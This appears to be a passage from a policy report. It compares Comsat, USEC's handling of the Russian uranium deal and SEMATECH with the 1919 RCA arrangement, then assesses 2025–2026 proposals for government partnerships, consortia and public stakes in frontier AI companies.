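These rules would have solved several of Hooper's problems with RCA. For instance, a carrier that could not get a satellite channel in the 1960s could complain to the FCC under the act.

Comsat did much of its work through Intelsat, an international organization founded in 1964 whose member countries jointly owned satellites. Comsat represented the United States, held the largest share and managed the system in its early years. Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, began linking North America and Europe in 1965. The United States thus got a leading position in global satellite communications without a state operator, as the Navy had wanted for radio.

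The charter did not control Intelsat. The president could supervise Comsat's dealings with foreign governments, but those governments had their own votes in the organization. Congress made the chain of command clearer when it named Comsat the sole US participant in Inmarsat, a similar organization for ships. The president could instruct Comsat on Inmarsat matters, and those instructions overrode the FCC's.

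The charter also did little for competition in satellite service. It called for "maximum competition" in equipment and services, but it created only one company to represent the United States in the global system. It allowed other satellite systems only where the government had unique needs or the national interest required them.

Congress changed course in 2000 with the ORBIT Act, which required Intelsat to become a private company by April 2001. Under the law, the FCC had to restrict Intelsat's American business if the privatization harmed competition. Many of the government's duties under the 1962 act lapsed on 17 March 2000, according to notes in the U.S. Code. Lockheed Martin, the defense contractor, bought Comsat later that year.

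The power to amend a company's charter doesn't help much if Congress is slow to use it. Congress had reserved the right to amend Comsat's charter at any time, so the government did not need to win an antitrust case first, but Congress still took 38 years to make this change. By comparison, the Justice Department broke up the radio group 13 years after RCA's founding.

### USEC and the Russian uranium

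In February 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian nuclear weapons over 20 years, to keep it from terrorists and hostile states. Russia would first dilute the uranium into fuel for ordinary power plants, and expected to earn about $12 billion. There was enough uranium for more than 20,000 weapons, according to *Privatizing U.S. National Security* (Arms Control Association, 1998). Thomas Neff of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who wrote it, had proposed the deal in 1991.

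The government chose the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC) as its buyer. Congress had created USEC in 1992 as a government-owned company to run two plants that enriched uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that sustains a nuclear reaction. USEC therefore sold the same product it was supposed to buy from Russia, and every Russian shipment took customers away from its own plants.

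This conflict appeared while the government still owned the company. In July 1996 Russia offered to raise its 1997 deliveries from the equivalent of 10 tons of weapons uranium to 18. USEC would take only 12, and it asked US officials to approve that figure without telling them about the larger offer. Neff writes that the government might never have learned of the offer without outside intervention. The two sides changed the contract to 18 tons that November. Falkenrath (1996) already warned about USEC's conflicts of interest as the sole American agent.

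The planned sale of USEC to private investors made things worse. USEC paid Russia for the enrichment, which made up about two-thirds of the fuel's value. Under a 1996 law, Russia had to find its own buyers for the natural uranium that made up the rest. In June 1998 three Western companies reached a preliminary agreement to buy that uranium for ten years. But US officials had been giving USEC large amounts of government uranium to raise the company's sale value. USEC planned to sell more than 60 million pounds of uranium by July 2005, which would push down the price of Russia's. The three companies then told Russia they would have to revise their offer.

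Several people warned the government before the sale:

- On 20 May 1998 Neff told national security officials that USEC's uranium sales could endanger the Russian deal.
- On 26 June Senator Pete Domenici, who had helped write the privatization law, gave the president's national security adviser the same warning. He never received an answer.
- On 17 July Russia's atomic energy minister, Yevgeny Adamov, wrote to Domenici that a private USEC might not be able to meet its commitments.

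Treasury and White House officials went ahead anyway. According to Neff, they falsely told colleagues that securities rules barred officials from discussing USEC even among themselves. USEC became a private company on 28 July. Five weeks later, President Boris Yeltsin told President Bill Clinton that he was about to announce the end of the deal. Clinton talked him out of it, and in October Congress provided $325 million to pay for the natural uranium from the 1997 and 1998 deliveries.

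Neff was defending his own idea, but later events supported his main concern. In 1999 USEC considered resigning as the government's agent unless it received $200 million, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor. USEC argued that falling fuel prices had cut the profit it expected from the deal. The Energy Department disputed this and paid nothing, and USEC decided that December to stay. The company acknowledged its security responsibilities but said its priority was to remain profitable for its shareholders.

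Neff calculated in 1998 that USEC's profits would roughly triple if the Russian deal collapsed, because the company could produce extra fuel in its own plants for less than it paid Russia. By 2000 the incentive to quit was probably weaker than this estimate suggests, since GAO found that USEC was still reselling the Russian enrichment for more, on average, than it paid. The limits on foreign ownership did not help with the conflict between USEC's profits and the deal, because American shareholders wanted profits too.

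USEC also had a reasonable defense. *A Response to Thomas Neff's 'Decision Time for the HEU Deal'*, also published by the Arms Control Association, argued that no other American company produced enriched uranium. USEC had customers for the Russian fuel, stocks to cover interruptions and the money to finance the purchases. Officials from the State and Energy departments and the National Security Council told GAO that USEC had done the job satisfactorily. It paid on time and accepted the shipments.

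Russia was responsible for much of the delay in deliveries. It stopped shipments three times because it could not sell its natural uranium, or would not sell it at the market price. Faulty shipping cylinders caused a fourth delay, and a Swiss company's legal claim against Russia caused a fifth. President Clinton ended the fifth delay with an emergency order protecting the payments to Russia from seizure.

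Columbia Climate School's *Fletcher Newton Oral History* (2026) recounts that the deal reached its goal of 500 tons in 2013, so USEC succeeded at its main security task. But the sale saved the government less money than it seemed to. The Treasury received about $1.9 billion. Besides the $325 million for Russian uranium, the Energy Department announced in October 2000 that it would spend $630 million, partly to keep a plant that USEC was closing ready for an emergency. Together these equal about half of the sale price, though the government might have had some of the same costs if it had kept the company.

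Oversight was weak even though the duties were in writing. A 1998 executive order, reprinted in the U.S. Code (2014), set up a committee of officials to monitor the Russian deal and the limits on foreign ownership. The order also required a procedure for replacing USEC as the government's agent, but the committee had none when USEC considered resigning in 1999 and still had none in December 2000. This strengthened USEC's bargaining position. Government Executive (2001) reported that handing the work to the Energy Department would cost taxpayers billions. Adamov asked why the agreement should "compensate the USEC for its low economic efficiency."

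USEC's finances never recovered for long. Its stock lost more than 60 percent of its value between the sale and October 2000. In 2001 it stopped enriching uranium at its Ohio plant, leaving only its plant in Paducah, Kentucky. That plant dated from 1952 and used far more electricity than its competitors' plants, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *USEC Fact Sheet* (2013). USEC spent years trying to replace it with more efficient centrifuges but never got a commercial plant running. Paducah stopped enriching uranium in 2013, the Russian deal ended that December, and USEC filed for bankruptcy protection in March 2014. It emerged in September as Centrus Energy.

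Old plants and low fuel prices probably did more to bankrupt USEC than its security task did. A government-owned company would have had the same plants and faced the same prices. Still, the United States had put one company in charge of both its enrichment plants and its Russian supply. By the time USEC went bankrupt, the only commercial enrichment plant operating in the country belonged to Urenco, a European company.

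### SEMATECH and its members

Japan overtook the United States as the largest producer of computer chips in 1985, and defense officials worried that American weapons would come to depend on foreign chips. In August 1987, Intel, IBM, Texas Instruments, AT&T and other American companies founded SEMATECH to improve how they made chips. It soon had fourteen members. The Defense Department paid about half of SEMATECH's annual budget of $200 million.

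SEMATECH's rules avoided some of the problems of the radio patent pool. The consortium could not sell chips, and its members could still do their own research and compete for customers. Nobody divided the market among them the way RCA had divided its orders between General Electric and Westinghouse.

Much like Bullard, officials from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, attended SEMATECH's board meetings without being members. But DARPA also controlled the federal money. In 1988 it made SEMATECH promise a detailed operating plan and spend at least 20 percent of its budget on outside research, according to GAO's *Federal Research* (1992). Congress had created an advisory council to oversee the federal role, but GAO's *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989) found that the council still had no members two years after the consortium's founding.

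SEMATECH's original goal was to restore American leadership in chip manufacturing by the end of 1992. In the summer of 1992, GAO expected SEMATECH to show by the deadline that American equipment alone could produce the most advanced chips. American companies would then match their Japanese competitors in equipment but still have higher costs, because more of the Japanese companies' chips met specifications. SEMATECH had also lost time by planning to spend most of its money on its own factory. It shifted toward helping equipment suppliers in 1989, after learning that its members planned to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their advanced factories from American companies.

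#### Research spending and market share

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, used data on 71 firms, including six SEMATECH members, to compare members' research spending with that of other companies. They adjusted for each firm's usual spending, its age and industry-wide changes. They estimated that membership cut research spending by about 1.4 percent of sales. That came to roughly $300 million a year, or 9 percent of the industry's research spending.

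Lower spending was not necessarily bad. If several companies had been paying for the same experiments, they could share one set of results and learn just as much for less money. Irwin and Klenow concluded that this probably happened, and they argued that companies had enough reason to share research without a government subsidy.

*SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) found serious problems with this study. Flamm and Wang could not reproduce many of its results, and the study had switched two sets of estimates. Only 38 of its 71 firms manufactured integrated circuits, the kind of chip SEMATECH worked on. Flamm and Wang added 46 firms and five more years of data. Their estimates still suggested that members spent somewhat less on research, but the uncertainty was large and the results changed with the choice of firms and methods.

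They also rejected the argument about subsidies. Two companies that share the early stages of a project might fund later research that neither would have funded alone. Society can also gain more from an invention than the inventor earns, which may justify public support even when competitors learn nothing from it.

Perhaps the best evidence of SEMATECH's value is that its members kept paying after federal funding ended in 1996, and even contributed more than before. This is more convincing than the spending estimates because the companies were risking their own money. But it also suggests that they could have paid a larger share from the beginning.

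The evidence that SEMATECH helped American chipmakers gain market share is weaker. They did regain share from Japanese firms after it was founded, but the dollar had fallen, a trade agreement had limited Japanese competition, and demand had shifted from memory chips toward microprocessors. Irwin and Klenow thought these changes might explain most of the recovery. They found higher profits among SEMATECH's members but no clear effect on investment or productivity.

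#### The companies left out

Members paid 1 percent of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with $20 million in sales would have paid 5 percent, while one with $3 billion would have paid half a percent. GAO interviewed executives at ten American chipmakers outside the consortium. Most said their companies were too small to afford the dues, and the ten companies had generally gained little or nothing from the consortium's research. Half of the executives still thought the consortium was at least moderately improving the industry's competitive position.

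The most damaging complaint about SEMATECH was that its members at first had the exclusive right, for a year, to buy new machines it helped suppliers develop. Taxpayers were therefore helping some American companies keep new equipment from others. Rodgers (2025), in *Semiconductor Subsidies?*, recalls that this arrangement kept engineers from Cypress Semiconductor, which Rodgers then ran, from seeing a new chip-etching machine at a trade show. Rodgers had testified against SEMATECH in 1987 and thinks it contributed nothing important. That judgment goes further than the evidence supports, but GAO confirms that the exclusive rights existed.

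SEMATECH's one-year rule was similar to RCA's refusal to sell vacuum tubes to its rivals in ship radio. SEMATECH dropped the rule in 1991 because suppliers needed to sell worldwide. Its members could still order and receive new machines first, an advantage that Irwin and Klenow put at six to nine months.

SEMATECH also turned away foreign companies, including NEC, which had a factory in the United States, and Hitachi's American subsidiary. Two American members, LSI Logic and Micron, announced in 1992 that they were leaving, and a third, Harris, did so in 1993. They complained that too much money was going to equipment makers. By 1999 the consortium had reorganized as International SEMATECH, with eight American and five foreign members. Shared research evidently did not depend on excluding foreign companies, at least once the Japanese threat had faded.

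### How the three compare with radio

| | RCA | Comsat | USEC | SEMATECH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of public duties | None specific to the company | Federal charter | Privatization law and agreements with the government | Conditions on federal funding |
| Government's main way in | An invited officer at board meetings | The FCC, the courts and three of fifteen directors | A committee of officials | DARPA's control of half the budget |
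| Foreign participation | Up to 20 percent of the stock | Up to 20 percent of the shares not held by carriers | Restricted by law | None at first |
| How the arrangement ended | Antitrust settlement in 1932 | New law in 2000 | Russian deal completed in 2013, bankruptcy in 2014 | Federal funding ended in 1996 |

Comsat's charter fixed RCA's worst accountability problem by giving the company public duties and naming the officials who could enforce them. But USEC shows that written duties can still fail if the responsible officials don't prepare for the company to refuse to carry them out.

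USEC's security task was easier to monitor than RCA's general purpose of protecting American radio because it had a clear target. Anyone with the delivery figures could see how much weapons uranium Russia had diluted and how far it was behind schedule. But the target did not give USEC's shareholders a reason to want the deal to succeed.

SEMATECH did the most to preserve competition, because its members shared research but sold their chips separately. It still favored large American companies over small ones. Its dependence on federal grants gave DARPA some of the bargaining power that the Navy lacked after 1919, but only until the grants ended.

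These comparisons can show that a problem is possible, but not how common it is. The three ventures also differed from RCA in many ways. Comsat worked in a new industry that relied on government rockets, USEC inherited aging government plants, and SEMATECH's members were already large and successful, so it is hard to credit a good result to the charter or blame a bad one on private ownership. USEC's history before its sale shows that a government-owned company could also put its business ahead of its public task.

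Three famous cases are also a poor sample. GAO mentions other government-industry consortia that the federal government joined or considered in the same period, for electric batteries, high-definition television and superconductors. A general claim about such arrangements would have to account for those cases, and for companies that received government favors but attracted little attention. Even with data on more than a hundred firms, economists did not produce a precise estimate of SEMATECH's effect on research spending.

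## What champions and consortia are proposed for frontier AI?

Most current proposals would help the American AI industry as a whole, whereas the Navy in 1919 picked out one company. Several would also require companies to give more in return than RCA did, such as shares, audits or board seats. The proposal closest to a monopoly is for an international project that would ban its members from training the most advanced models anywhere else. In Washington, politicians from both parties spent the summer of 2026 discussing the simpler idea of the public owning part of the AI companies. That would give Americans a share of the profits, but also give the government a financial reason to regulate those companies less strictly.

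### A bargain with the whole industry

Buchanan and Collins (2025), who both worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, propose a trade between the government and the leading AI companies in *The AI Grand Bargain*. They think private investors can pay for AI's growth, but the companies now need things only the government can provide or speed up.

The first is electricity. Anthropic estimated that AI would require 50 gigawatts of new American power by 2028, roughly what Argentina uses. The companies would pay for the new supply, and the government would shorten the wait for permits and grid connections. The government would also make it easier for foreign scientists to come and stay. To protect model weights from foreign spies, it would share intelligence about hacking attempts, help vet recruits and advise on security.

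In return, the companies would help the armed forces and intelligence agencies use their models. Companies doing national security work would have to meet strict security standards, as other defense contractors do. The companies would also do more safety testing with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that examines new models.

This bargain would be better for competition than the radio settlement because it doesn't choose one lab over the others. But the companies would give up less than it first appears, because selling AI to the Pentagon is a business opportunity. Their real concessions are the security standards and the testing, and the testing would stay voluntary. Buchanan advises AI companies, including Anthropic, as the article discloses. Those ties justify a close look at what the public would get, though they don't cast doubt on the electricity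 shortage.

Buchanan and Collins compare their plan to the building of the American railroads, when private companies did most of the work and the government set rules for track gauges, air brakes and the coupling of cars. The comparison supports binding rules more than it supports voluntary testing, since brake rules would have achieved little if railroads could ignore them. The railroads also became so powerful that Congress created a federal commission in 1887 to regulate them. Buchanan and Collins expect "constant renegotiation and rebalancing" between the government and the labs. Hooper had a similar relationship with RCA, and he kept losing because he had no rule to enforce.

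### A national consortium

The Trump administration already has a large public AI project, the Genesis Mission, which it launched in November 2025 to combine the Energy Department's seventeen national laboratories, federal supercomputers and scientific data in one AI platform for research. In *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, an essay in The Hamiltonian Journal, the political science graduate Benson Pham argues that Genesis can produce discoveries but has no way to coordinate private companies or get power plants and data centers built.

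Pham would fill the gap with a National AGI Consortium. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at nearly all mental work. Congress would charter the consortium, and companies would hold a majority on its board and match the federal money. It would do three jobs:

- speed up energy permits and grid connections, and share the national laboratories' computing power;
- pay for research that no single company has enough reason to fund, such as methods for testing models and understanding how they work;
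- keep federal purchasing competitive, so that no company monopolizes the resources the government supports.

The consortium could not develop AGI products of its own. Independent auditors would check its spending, the Defense Department would oversee it, and Congress would have to renew it every five years.

These rules would protect the public more than RCA's articles of incorporation did. The charter would set out duties that anyone could read, and the arrangement would lapse if Congress did nothing, whereas Congress had to pass a new law to change course with Comsat.

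Pham also answers three objections, including one from libertarians, who doubt that officials know enough to invest well. Pham replies that the consortium would clear obstacles without choosing which company builds AGI. This is convincing for permits and power lines, which many companies could use, but less so for Pham's suggestion that the government guarantee demand by promising to buy AI services, because officials would have to choose the sellers. Competitive bidding would help, but large labs would still find it easier than small ones to meet the government's requirements.

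Other conservatives accept the aim but expect waste, and point to the permits and added policy conditions that slowed federal subsidies for chip factories. In response, Pham proposes releasing money only as projects reach agreed milestones.

The hardest objection for Pham is that companies will capture the program. The essay relies on audits, competition and the five-year renewal to prevent this. But Pham also wants the consortium to spread its benefits among states with data centers, districts with defense contractors, and research universities, so that their representatives will defend it. Those representatives would have just as much reason to renew the consortium if it stopped being useful. The essay's example, SEMATECH, does not show that a deadline solves this problem, because its federal funding ended after its own board voted in 1994 to stop taking the money after 1996.

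Pham also gives SEMATECH more credit for the recovery of American chipmakers than the evidence supports. Still, SEMATECH's membership rules are a useful warning. A board run by the largest AI labs might also favor its own members, for instance in access to shared computing power, so the charter would need to guarantee access for outside companies.

### An international project

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, has looked to Intelsat, Comsat's international partner, as a model. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat gave the United States control when it mattered most while giving its allies a real say. Under the first agreement, in 1964, the United States had about 60 percent of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 percent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percent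 on top of the American share, so the Americans had to persuade at least some European members.

The Intelsat agreement came only two years after Congress chartered Comsat. The United States got its terms quickly by promising to renegotiate later, and in 1973 new agreements capped its vote at 40 percent. The paper suggests that a country with a large technological lead might accept the same trade for AI. It claims only that Intelsat would be a good design for a joint AGI project, not that such a project is a good idea.

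A later Forethought note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), tentatively supports such a project. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would agree to ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build its models.

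The United States would own 52 percent of the project and the other founders 15 percent. Another 10 percent would be for countries in good standing, including those that stay outside the project but agree not to train frontier models. Later members, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 percent.

The United States could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release model weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The second condition would probably protect the allies better than the first. Only countries could vote, so if companies and individuals bought the whole 23 percent, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points. That would give it 67.5 percent of the votes, enough to meet the first condition alone, but it would still need the support of five other founders to meet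 the second.

Besides relying on votes, the plan would give every founder access to a switch that could shut down the project's data centers, half of which would be outside the United States. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, so the United States could not simply take over the finished system. Neither RCA's foreign partners nor the Navy had anything comparable.

However, this settlement would be harsher for a private lab than the one in 1919. RCA's rivals could still build radios and fight it in court, while a lab that didn't win a contract would have to stop frontier training. The note accepts that centralization could reduce innovation and lead to abuses of power.

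It would also be harder to set up than Intelsat. Forethought points out that the US government controlled the rockets needed to launch satellites, whereas private companies own almost all the specialized chips used for AI. The allies would have more bargaining power this time because the most advanced chips depend on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands. That dependence gives the United States a reason to make a deal and the allies a reason to hold out for better terms.

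Foreign shareholding could provide some of the same international participation without a treaty. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that private companies develop AGI within a framework set by government, while people around the world buy their shares. This is almost the reverse of RCA's 20 percent limit on foreign stock. Bostrom describes the arrangement as close to the status quo and supports it only tentatively. Its advantage is that foreigners who own part of an American lab have a reason to want it to succeed. But shares give foreign governments no say over how the lab's models are used, and the arrangement still depends on the host government to regulate well and not seize the company.

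### The Intel precedent

In August 2025 the US government took a 9.9 percent stake in Intel, the struggling American chipmaker, and became its largest shareholder. The government did not need a new appropriation because it paid with unspent money from the CHIPS Act of 2022, which Congress had passed to subsidize chip factories. By July 2026 Intel's shares had risen nearly 400 percent, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*.

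It is hard to say how much of this gain the government caused. Chip stocks had risen generally, although Intel's rose far more than the industry's main index. The government may have helped by promoting Intel to potential customers. In Patterson and Mallaby's Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Mallaby cites a New York Times report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called technology executives, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and asked them to consider Intel when they needed chips.

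Those calls would have worked much like the Navy's pressure on General Electric. Lutnick's department also administers export controls, so a chip buyer might hesitate to refuse him even if he never mentioned them. Intel's competitors could lose orders without any public decision to challenge. Security may still be a good reason to support Intel, since the United States depends heavily on chips made in Taiwan. But a subsidy with published conditions could have done this without making the government a shareholder.

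How well the investment has worked also depends on the goal it is judged by. One stated aim of the CHIPS Act was to create jobs, and Mallaby says Intel has cut about 15 percent of its workforce since the government invested. Taxpayers have made a large gain on paper, but they will not receive it unless the government sells its stake.

The Intel deal is part of a much larger change. A Council on Foreign Relations tracker counted 30 announced federal investments of this kind, worth $26.7 billion, spread across several departments. Patterson notes that no single law covers them as a portfolio, and sees no single official responsible for the strategy. During the 2008 financial crisis, the government took about 60 percent of General Motors and 92 percent of the insurer AIG, but had sold both stakes by about 2013. The new investments have no obvious end date.

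The legal basis for these investments is also uncertain. A lawsuit against Intel argues that the government needs authorization from Congress to become a part-owner of a publicly traded company. A House bill to renew the Defense Production Act would create a legal framework for such stakes, including those the government already holds. That would make their legal position more like Comsat's than RCA's, though a framework written after the deals were made is likely to do more to approve them than to restrain them.

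### OpenAI's offer

In spring 2026, OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI produces. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already been pitching government ownership to officials in private, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026). On 5 June, President Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said. Vice President JD Vance later said that Trump would rather have people own part of the companies in advance ("pre-distribution") than hand out cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*.

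The offer became more specific in July. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) carried a report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* put the stake at 1 to 5 percent and said the talks had gone on for more than a year. A person familiar with the proposal told Axios that the conversations were very preliminary. OpenAI wanted other labs to give similar stakes, and the shares might go into "Trump accounts," government-backed investment accounts for children.

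PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported on 6 July that Anthropic and the White House had held no talks about the government taking a stake in the company. Anthropic had not refused a stake, and it has supported related ideas. It had earlier put forward a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, as one way to spread the wealth from AI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that taxes on AI companies or on capital gains could pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor.

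The best argument for the offer is about inequality. If AI does more of the work, a larger share of income will go to company owners rather than wage earners. Mallaby notes that the richest 1 percent of Americans hold nearly a third of the country's wealth, while the poorer half holds 2.5 percent. Shares given out early would let everyone gain if the companies grew.

But 5 percent of one company would be worth little to each American. If OpenAI is worth $852 billion, the stake is worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 per person. That is a one-time amount, and nobody could spend it until the company paid dividends or the fund sold shares. Matching gifts from the other labs would raise the total, but the public would still own only a small part of the industry.

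It is less clear what OpenAI would get in return. General Electric, by contrast, asked Bullard how it would recover its costs. Mallaby suspects that OpenAI wants investors to believe the government will send it contracts, which would help it go public. Patterson is less sure that the company needs such help, given its access to capital. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win favor with the administration. Nobody outside the talks can confirm OpenAI's motive, but the Intel calls show why a company might expect favors from a government that owns its stock.

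Axios reports that a deal with the AI labs, unlike the Intel stake, would probably need an act of Congress. That would benefit the public, because legislators could attach conditions before the shares changed hands.

### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own far more. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which he introduced in the US Senate on 18 June 2026, would tax AI companies in their own stock until a public fund owned half of each one. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI, including labs, chipmakers, data center operators and makers of advanced robots. The fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

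Each company would issue the fund as many new shares as it already had outstanding, which would halve existing shareholders' ownership. Sanders's office calls this a one-time tax, but the bill would apply it again whenever the company issued more stock, including stock for employees. A lab would have to give the fund one share for every share it sold to an investor. That would make it much more expensive for a growing company to raise money or pay its staff in shares.

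A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and choose as many directors for each company as the shares allowed. The president would appoint the commissioners from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, with the Senate's consent, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter. With exactly half the shareholder votes, it could usually block a proposal that needed a majority, but it could not pass one alone.

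The bill would do more for accountability than anything the Navy arranged with RCA. Unlike Bullard, the fund's directors would have votes and a legal duty to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the other shareholders' expense. But these goals often conflict, which would leave the directors a great deal of discretion. For example, a director could support a new data center because it kept the company solvent or oppose it because of its emissions.

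Competition is a harder problem, because the same commission would own half of OpenAI, Anthropic and every other large lab. The bill forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate competitors' conduct, or in a way that has that effect. This would guard against the kind of arrangement that General Electric and Westinghouse made through RCA. But if the commission voted for the same safety delay at two rival labs, one of them could argue that the commission had coordinated their conduct. The bill needs an exception for safety measures, or a separate regulator to impose them.

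The promised payments depend on profits that many of the companies do not have. Sanders's office expects an annual distribution of 5 percent of $7 trillion, or $350 billion, which is just over $1,000 per person. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends, since the fund could not sell its shares. The public would own only half of each company, so the companies would have to pay all shareholders a total of $700 billion a year. OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, according to Lichtenberg. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies were unprofitable.

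His office also says the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The Treasury would not owe anyone money, but a fund holding half the shares would take half the loss.

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill's practical effect in the summer of 2026 was probably to make a gift of 5 percent look modest.

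### The proposals beside the 1919 bargain

| Arrangement | Who owns the companies | Who is favored | What the state gives | What the state gets | Are rivals included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCA in 1919 | Private shareholders, mostly American | One company | Encouragement and help abroad | American control and an officer at board meetings | No, though the largest joined later |
| Buchanan and Collins's bargain | Private shareholders | The leading labs | Faster permits, visas, help against spies | Help with military AI, voluntary tests | Yes |
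| National AGI Consortium | Private shareholders | Its members | Matching funds, permits, computing power | Shared research | Only if they can join |
| Genesis Mission | The state owns the laboratories | Government research | Supercomputers and data | Scientific discoveries | Not a company |
| Forethought's joint project | Member states and investors own the project | Its contractors | Money and a monopoly on frontier training | 52 percent for the United States | Only as contractors |
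| Bostrom's open investment | Shareholders worldwide | No single company | A legal framework, less risk of seizure | Responsible development under its rules | Yes |
| Intel stake | Private shareholders and the state | Intel | CHIPS Act money | 9.9 percent of the stock | No |
| OpenAI's offer | Private shareholders and the public | OpenAI, unless others join | Nothing stated | Up to 5 percent of the stock | Invited |
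| Sanders's bill | Half private, half public | No single company | Nothing | Half the stock, votes, board seats | All above the size limit |

The Intel stake is the closest match to RCA, because officials chose one company and then helped it informally. OpenAI's offer could become similar if no other lab took part.

None of these plans depends mainly on a limit on foreign ownership, the firmest rule in RCA's articles of incorporation. That seems sensible because the leading labs are already American.

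### Can a shareholder regulate its own company?

When OpenAI discussed its gift, the White House was still deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely. Axios pointed out that a government with a stake in the company would have a financial interest in that decision.

To estimate the size of this interest, suppose again that OpenAI is worth $852 billion and the public owns 5 percent, a stake of $42.6 billion. If a safety delay cut the company's value by 2 percent, the public would lose about $0.85 billion, or about $2.50 per American. A serious accident could easily cost more, so even a government that cared only about money would have good reason to order the delay if it expected the delay to prevent one.

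Under Sanders's bill, the amounts would be much larger. A safety rule that lowered the $7 trillion fund's value by 2 percent would cost it $140 billion, or about $400 per person. Voters expecting a $1,000 check might well object. The fund's directors would have a legal duty to consider safety, but the members of Congress who wrote the rules would still need those voters' support.

The federal government already has a financial interest in the labs because it taxes corporate profits at 21 percent, which makes a 5 percent stake look less alarming. But the tax applies to every profitable company, so the government gains little if one lab takes customers from another. If it owned part of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, it would profit when OpenAI took Anthropic's customers, and it could also hurt Anthropic by delaying its next model. Equal stakes in all the labs would remove this reason to favor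 one of them, but would still give the government a reason to protect them from new companies.

USEC's history suggests this concern is realistic. While the government still owned the company, officials tried to raise its sale value in ways that threatened the Russian uranium deal.

Supporters of public shares can reply that the government could put different people in charge of dividends and safety. Congress could give the shares to an independent trustee with no vote and no contact with the regulator. A separate agency, whose budget would not depend on the fund, could decide on releases under published safety standards. Putting the shares directly into individual accounts would further separate dividends from safety decisions, because officials would not own the shares.

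This would remove much of the conflict only if the law also prevented the president from directing both sides. Millions of new shareholders would still exert political pressure. OpenAI's offer also poses a problem that no trustee could solve, because the company was negotiating a gift with the same administration that was reviewing its models. Congress could avoid the appearance of a trade by setting one rule for every lab instead of accepting one lab's offer.

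A tax would be a simpler way for the government to collect money from the labs without owning shares or choosing directors. The AI governance adviser Kevin Bankston responded to the OpenAI report, "JUST. TAX. THEM." Others have suggested taking a percentage of the labs' pre-tax income or taxing each unit of text their models process. A tax on profits would raise little while the labs were losing money, whereas shares could gain value long before the first profit. A tax on usage would raise money sooner, but customers would probably pay part of it.

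### Less government, or more?

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposed Sanders's plan because he thought nationalization "will accelerate the corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward." He feared that the United States might beat China in AI and still end up with Chinese-style surveillance. If the government both owned the labs and used their models for policing, fewer people would be able to refuse it, whereas private owners can at least decline a contract or sue.

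This objection is strongest against state control of every lab, and much weaker against a small non-voting stake. It also applies to informal partnerships like the Navy's with General Electric. A company that depends on the government for power permits and contracts may find it hard to refuse a request, whoever owns its shares. Published rules and a right of appeal would address that problem better than private ownership alone.

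Critics of large technology companies have the opposite worry, that public support will entrench the leading companies. David Sherman of the cloud company io.net told Axios that a stake in OpenAI would give one company a government stamp of approval while smaller developers struggled to afford AI services and chips. Even help open to every company can entrench the leaders. Only a few companies can use gigawatts of new electricity, so they would gain most from the faster permits that Buchanan and Collins want.

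Refusing all help would not necessarily bring more competition, since the largest labs are best able to wait for permits or build abroad. It would be better to attach conditions before giving the help, which the Navy waited too long to do with RCA. The government could require a lab that received federal land or priority on the grid to sell some computing power to smaller companies and universities at published prices.

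Some critics would treat the largest labs more like utilities. The companies would stay private, but they would have to serve customers on fair terms and could not cut off a business for competing with them. Comsat had a similar duty. The case for this duty is weaker in AI as long as several labs offer comparable models, because a customer who gets bad terms can switch. Regulators might also freeze today's products and prices while the technology is changing quickly. Congress could limit both problems by applying the rules only to a lab that kept a dominant share of some market for several years.

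The government could also build its own models and leave the private labs alone, much as the Navy kept its own radio stations. A public model could let agencies do sensitive work without depending on a company that might raise its price or refuse the job. The Genesis Mission already gives the government some of the computers and scientists it would need.

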